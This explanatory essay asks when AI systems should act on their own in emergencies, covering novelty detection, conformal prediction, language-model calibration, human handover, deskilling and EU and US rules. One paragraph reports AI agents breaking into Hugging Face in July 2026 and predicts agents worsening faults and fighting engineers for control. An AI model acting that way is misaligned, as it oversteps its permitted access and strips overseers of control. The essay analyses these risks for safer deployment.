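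Ilievski and colleagues favour teams of people and AI because people are better at learning from a few examples and coping with changed conditions, while machine learning is better at handling large amounts of complex data. An AI adviser can suggest something people would have missed, as BenevolentAI's software did with baricitinib, and people can test it before anyone relies on it. Ilievski and colleagues say such teams work only if people can assess the AI's answers and see the reasons behind them.

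The argument for letting AI act is that people may be too slow, or may make the result worse. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear strategy, argued in 2019 that modern missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and proposed an AI system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors scored 74% on written diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little from using a model that outscored them. But the cases involved known diseases, and the result may not carry over to a new disease.

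### Detecting an unfamiliar case

Novelty detection means flagging an input that is unlike the training data. One method measures distance. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and a program records which features are typical of each known class. With only one feature, the squared distance of a new input, x, from a class is:

d² = (x − μ)² / σ²

Here μ is the class average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the class varies. Suppose X-rays of bacterial pneumonia average 50 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 5. An X-ray scoring 70 is four standard deviations from the average, so the program flags it. The Mahalanobis distance, a common version, does the same for many features at once.

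The weakness is that a new disease might score 52. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that nothing in training pushes a network to learn features that don't help it separate its training classes. They trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which didn't require it to tell cats from dogs, and then showed it dogs. Given one picture of a dog and one from a training class, the distance method ranked the dog as more unusual only 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

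Another method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. The models tend to disagree when the data support more than one answer. But their disagreement only reflects uncertainty about which known label fits best, so the method can miss a case that no label fits. For example, five models trained to tell bacterial from viral pneumonia might all label a new disease "viral". Li and colleagues also show that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as training data grow, so the method gives less warning in well-studied fields.

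A single model's own uncertainty has the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, setting the uncertainty threshold so that 5% of familiar pictures were wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures passed as familiar.

Obvious fixes helped only partly. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that group, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger models did better, but even with the largest, a detector trained on examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar pictures would have ranked more than one pair in 20 wrongly on a hard test.

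These are tests of image classifiers, and the hard cases were deliberately similar to the familiar ones. The results show that a detector can easily miss a new case that looks like an old one, but not that it would miss a hurricane in data about ordinary rain.

### Conformal prediction

A system can report a range of answers wide enough to include the correct one a chosen percentage of the time, instead of judging whether a case is new. Conformal prediction does this for any model, with a mathematical guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version.

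Suppose a hospital has a program that forecasts daily admissions. The hospital takes 99 past days that the program didn't train on and lists the size of the error on each. For a range meant to contain the actual number of admissions 90% of the time, the hospital sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 12 patients. If the program forecasts 200 admissions tomorrow, the hospital reports a range of 188 to 212.

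The guarantee holds because, if tomorrow is a day like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. Statisticians call such days exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change how probable the data are.

That assumption fails on the first day of an epidemic. Tomorrow's error is much more likely to be the largest than the smallest, and the range can miss far more than 10% of the time. Barber and colleagues show this with electricity use in Australia, where a method meant to capture the true value 90% of the time did so far less often over a long stretch. Researchers often call conformal prediction "distribution-free", which means only that the data can follow any distribution, as long as old and new cases share it. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data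 Distribution* (2024) warns that the term doesn't mean the method can withstand a distribution shift.

Barber and colleagues also work out how much of the guarantee survives. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to the same event. It is 0 if the conditions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the days are independent and all the old ones share one distribution, the loss is at most:

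n / (n + 1) × (2d − d²)

With 99 past days and a small shift of 0.05, the loss is at most about 10 percentage points, so the hospital can still count on at least 80%. With a shift of 0.5, the maximum loss rises to about 74 points, and the guarantee is almost useless. Giving recent days more weight helps when conditions drift slowly, but at the start of a crisis no recent day resembles tomorrow.

Other repairs need information that may not exist yet. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed, but this requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become, or having many new inputs from which to estimate it. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods for arbitrary shifts that keep adjusting the range, but they guarantee accuracy only on average over the whole stream of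 cases. A system could meet a 90% target over 1,000 cases and still be wrong about all of the first 100 patients with a new disease.

Conformal methods can also decide when a language model should abstain, or decline to answer, so that a person decides instead. This guarantee needs exchangeable cases too, and is easy to misread. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, not the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If a model abstains on 90 out of 100 questions and gets five of the other ten wrong, it has given a wrong answer to only 5% of the questions, but half of its answers are wrong.

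### Confidence in language models

A simpler approach is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an 80% chance. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models gave an 88% chance of being right and were right 79% of the time. The gap was largest on the hardest task. Asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models gave an average chance of 34.2%, although the true chance was 9.6%. On easy questions they were often underconfident.

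Some newer models do as well as a person. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated chance and the result, where 0 is perfect. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103 and the single human volunteer scored 0.105, but five models did worse than random guessing.

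It is easier to recognise an obviously unanswerable question than a problem that only looks solvable. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved problems in one area of mathematics that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 were left. The model's estimates of its chances averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems (10.3%). The estimates still had some use, since it solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

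This evidence comes from one model working on problems it had picked itself, with only nine successes. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a health department could use a model's confidence to decide which cases to check last, but it shouldn't let the model act alone whenever that confidence is above 60%.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help models recognize what they don't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises or outdated information, and found that training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that several models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that whether an answer was correct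 didn't predict abstention after controlling for confidence. A model that is confidently wrong about a new disease is therefore unlikely to abstain.

Better experiments could settle whether systems can detect novelty well enough. Developers could leave a whole kind of event out of training, as Sun and colleagues did with the strongest storms, fix the alarm threshold in advance, and count how many new and familiar cases set off the alarm. They would need to repeat this for many kinds of event, since a detector might catch floods but miss epidemics. For commercial language models, researchers could record the stated confidence during real events and score it against the facts once they are known. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes researchers for often introducing new models without measuring whether their confidence is reliable. If detectors caught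 most new cases across many such tests, including new cases that resemble old ones, Tane's position would be much stronger.

### When handing over helps

Even a good detector of novel cases is useful only if people do better than the AI on the cases it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system gets 2% of familiar cases and 40% of novel ones wrong, while people get 15% of familiar cases and 30% of novel ones wrong. The detector flags 5% of familiar cases and 80% of novel ones, and people decide the flagged cases.

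With handover, the error rate on familiar cases is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 15%, or 2.65%. On novel cases it is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 30%, or 32%. The total depends on how many cases are novel:

| Share of novel cases | AI alone | People alone | AI with handover | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary times) | 2.4% | 15.2% | 2.9% | About 6% |
| 40% (a crisis) | 17.2% | 21.0% | 14.4% | About 35% |

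In ordinary times, handing over flagged cases makes results slightly worse, because most of them are false alarms that the AI would have handled better. In the crisis, it prevents nearly three errors in every 100 cases. It starts to reduce errors overall when about 7.5% of cases are novel. An organisation that judges the arrangement by quiet years might therefore scrap it before a crisis in which it would help.

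But the table counts every error equally. At 1% novel cases, handover is still worthwhile if a mistake on a novel case does more than about eight times the harm of a mistake on a familiar one. That could easily be true if the novel case is the first patient in an epidemic.

The invented detector is also better than the image detectors that Li and colleagues tested, which would have flagged fewer than 40% of the novel cases at the same false-alarm rate. If it flagged 40%, the error rate in the crisis would be 16.0%, and handing over would lose more than half its benefit.

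### Can people take over?

The example assumes that people work as well in a crisis as on a normal day. For an organisation with 1,000 cases a day, the number sent to people would rise from about 58 to 350. If overwork raised their error rate on novel cases from 30% to more than about 39%, handing cases to them would do more harm than good. People may also fall behind, as Waymo's remote workers did during the San Francisco power cut.

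Another danger, described in Hochstein's reply to Tane, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), is that an AI agent might not recognise that a fault is new and would make it worse by repeatedly trying to fix it. Engineers would arrive late to find the original fault mixed up with everything the agent had done, and might even have to fight the agent for control. This is a prediction, but Hochstein supports it with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, behaving in ways people hadn't expected.

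He also mentions Air France Flight 447, where the automation did hand control to the pilots. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and with unreliable speed readings. They didn't recognise that the plane had stalled, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

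Pilots and doctors who rely on automation may also get out of practice, though the evidence is mixed. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies in which doctors began to use AI that points out growths. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so the patients or the workload may have changed too.

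Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients and other factors. The doctors used the AI for a limited time, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies afterwards, so a loss of skill over many years remains possible.

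There is better evidence that people trust wrong advice. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Sánchez also reports that wrong advice misled doctors who had training about AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to check, and its explanations don't consistently solve this. That is a particular problem in a new crisis, when nobody yet knows the right answer.

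Keeping a person in charge doesn't by itself make AI advice safe. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that in many fields, teams of people and AI do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Sánchez suggests that doctors form their own view before seeing the AI's, then check any disagreement. This might keep their opinion independent, but it takes time, and Sánchez presents it as a proposal that nobody has shown to improve patients' health.

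A trial could test whether people can take over from AI. Some teams would work with AI for a year and others without it. The researchers would then run surprise exercises in which the AI fails or gives wrong advice, and the number of cases sent to people rises sixfold. They would measure errors, delays and how long people take to understand the situation. If the AI-assisted teams did as well as the others, relying on people to take over would be a reasonable plan. If they did much worse, an organisation would have to give more staff regular practice or limit the AI's tasks.

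### Can anyone undo the mistake?

An organisation can accept more uncertainty when it can reverse an action cheaply. If p is the chance that the AI is right, the expected benefit of acting is:

p × (gain if right) − (1 − p) × (harm if wrong)

Overconfidence does less harm when the actions taken can be reversed. Suppose a program suspects contamination in a town's water, and that acting correctly is worth 10 points (all the numbers here are invented). If the program is wrong, closing a valve for an hour does 2 points of harm, while draining the reservoir does 50. At a 60% chance of being right, closing the valve has an expected benefit of 5.2 points and draining the reservoir has an expected loss of 14. If the program is as overconfident as the model in the mathematics study, and the true chance is 10%, closing the valve has an expected loss of 0.8 points and draining the reservoir has one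 of 44.

This is the main argument for staged use, which gives an AI system more freedom only as it earns it. A blogger called tian, in *Let the Agent Answer the Page First*, proposes four stages for software failures. They could apply to the water company like this:

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator | Summarises the sensor readings | Decide and act |
| Proposer | Recommends closing a valve | Decide and act |
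| Gated executor | Closes the valve after approval | Approve or refuse |
| Bounded automatic repair | Closes the valve alone, for up to an hour | Review it afterwards |

In this scheme, an AI that makes a mistake loses permission for one kind of action instead of all of them. But the AI advances mostly by handling familiar cases well, so the company should move it back a stage when conditions change, even if it hasn't made a mistake.

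A system also needs a safe default action for when it is uncertain and nobody answers. Stopping is often a good choice, but a program that stops sorting emergency calls leaves callers waiting. After Waymo's experience, designers should ask what would happen if every copy of the system used the default at the same time.

Drills on invented scenarios can reveal this kind of problem. Organisers might give the AI a false report, break a sensor or switch the AI off halfway through. They should include a cause that isn't in any plan, and time how long people take to notice a wrong action and reverse it. Even if the real crisis has a different cause, a drill can show that a hotline has too few staff.

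Another precaution is to supply the system with current, verified facts. A health agency could keep a list of what it knows about a new disease, with a date and source for each fact, and name someone to remove outdated entries. The system would search this list instead of the open web, and decline to answer when the list had nothing relevant. That should reduce errors from old training data and false reports online. The system could still draw a wrong conclusion from correct facts, and the list would be nearly empty on the first day.

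The agency can also compare the AI's forecast with one from a simple model built on known causes. If a hospital admits 40 patients a day and each stays ten days, it will eventually need about 400 beds for them. If an AI system forecasts 900, someone should find out why. The system may have picked up a real rise in admissions, or it may have learned a pattern that no longer holds. The simple model could also be wrong, for example if patients with the new disease stay for three weeks, but staff can see and check its assumptions.

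Failing to evacuate a town before a flood is as irreversible as launching a missile, so waiting for a person to decide is not automatically the cautious choice. Investigators could estimate how many decisions are reversible by reviewing past crises and recording, for each wrong action, when someone noticed it, how long it took to undo and how much harm remained. If most mistakes were easy to reverse in the time available, the case for letting AI act would be stronger, even if it were poor at recognizing new situations. If people usually noticed too late, a short list of "reversible" actions would be falsely reassuring.

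### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that prioritise emergency calls, sort emergency patients or help keep power and water supplies safe. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely.

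Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings, and developers may need to provide backups or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning while in use, they must limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next. Neither article explicitly requires a system to detect an unfamiliar case or limits how many cases one person may oversee. Another article requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

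These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Purely military systems are exempt.

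The Act also has an emergency procedure, Article 46, which lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into use before the usual assessment is complete, to protect life or public security. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 15. In the most urgent cases, civil protection agencies can start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they have to stop and discard the results, but this doesn't undo actions already taken, such as sending an ambulance to the wrong address.

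The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023, addresses novelty more directly. It recommends that organisations document a system's knowledge limits, have a way to switch it off, and show that it can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The framework covers all uses of AI rather than emergency management in particular, and it leaves each organisation to work out its own system's limits.
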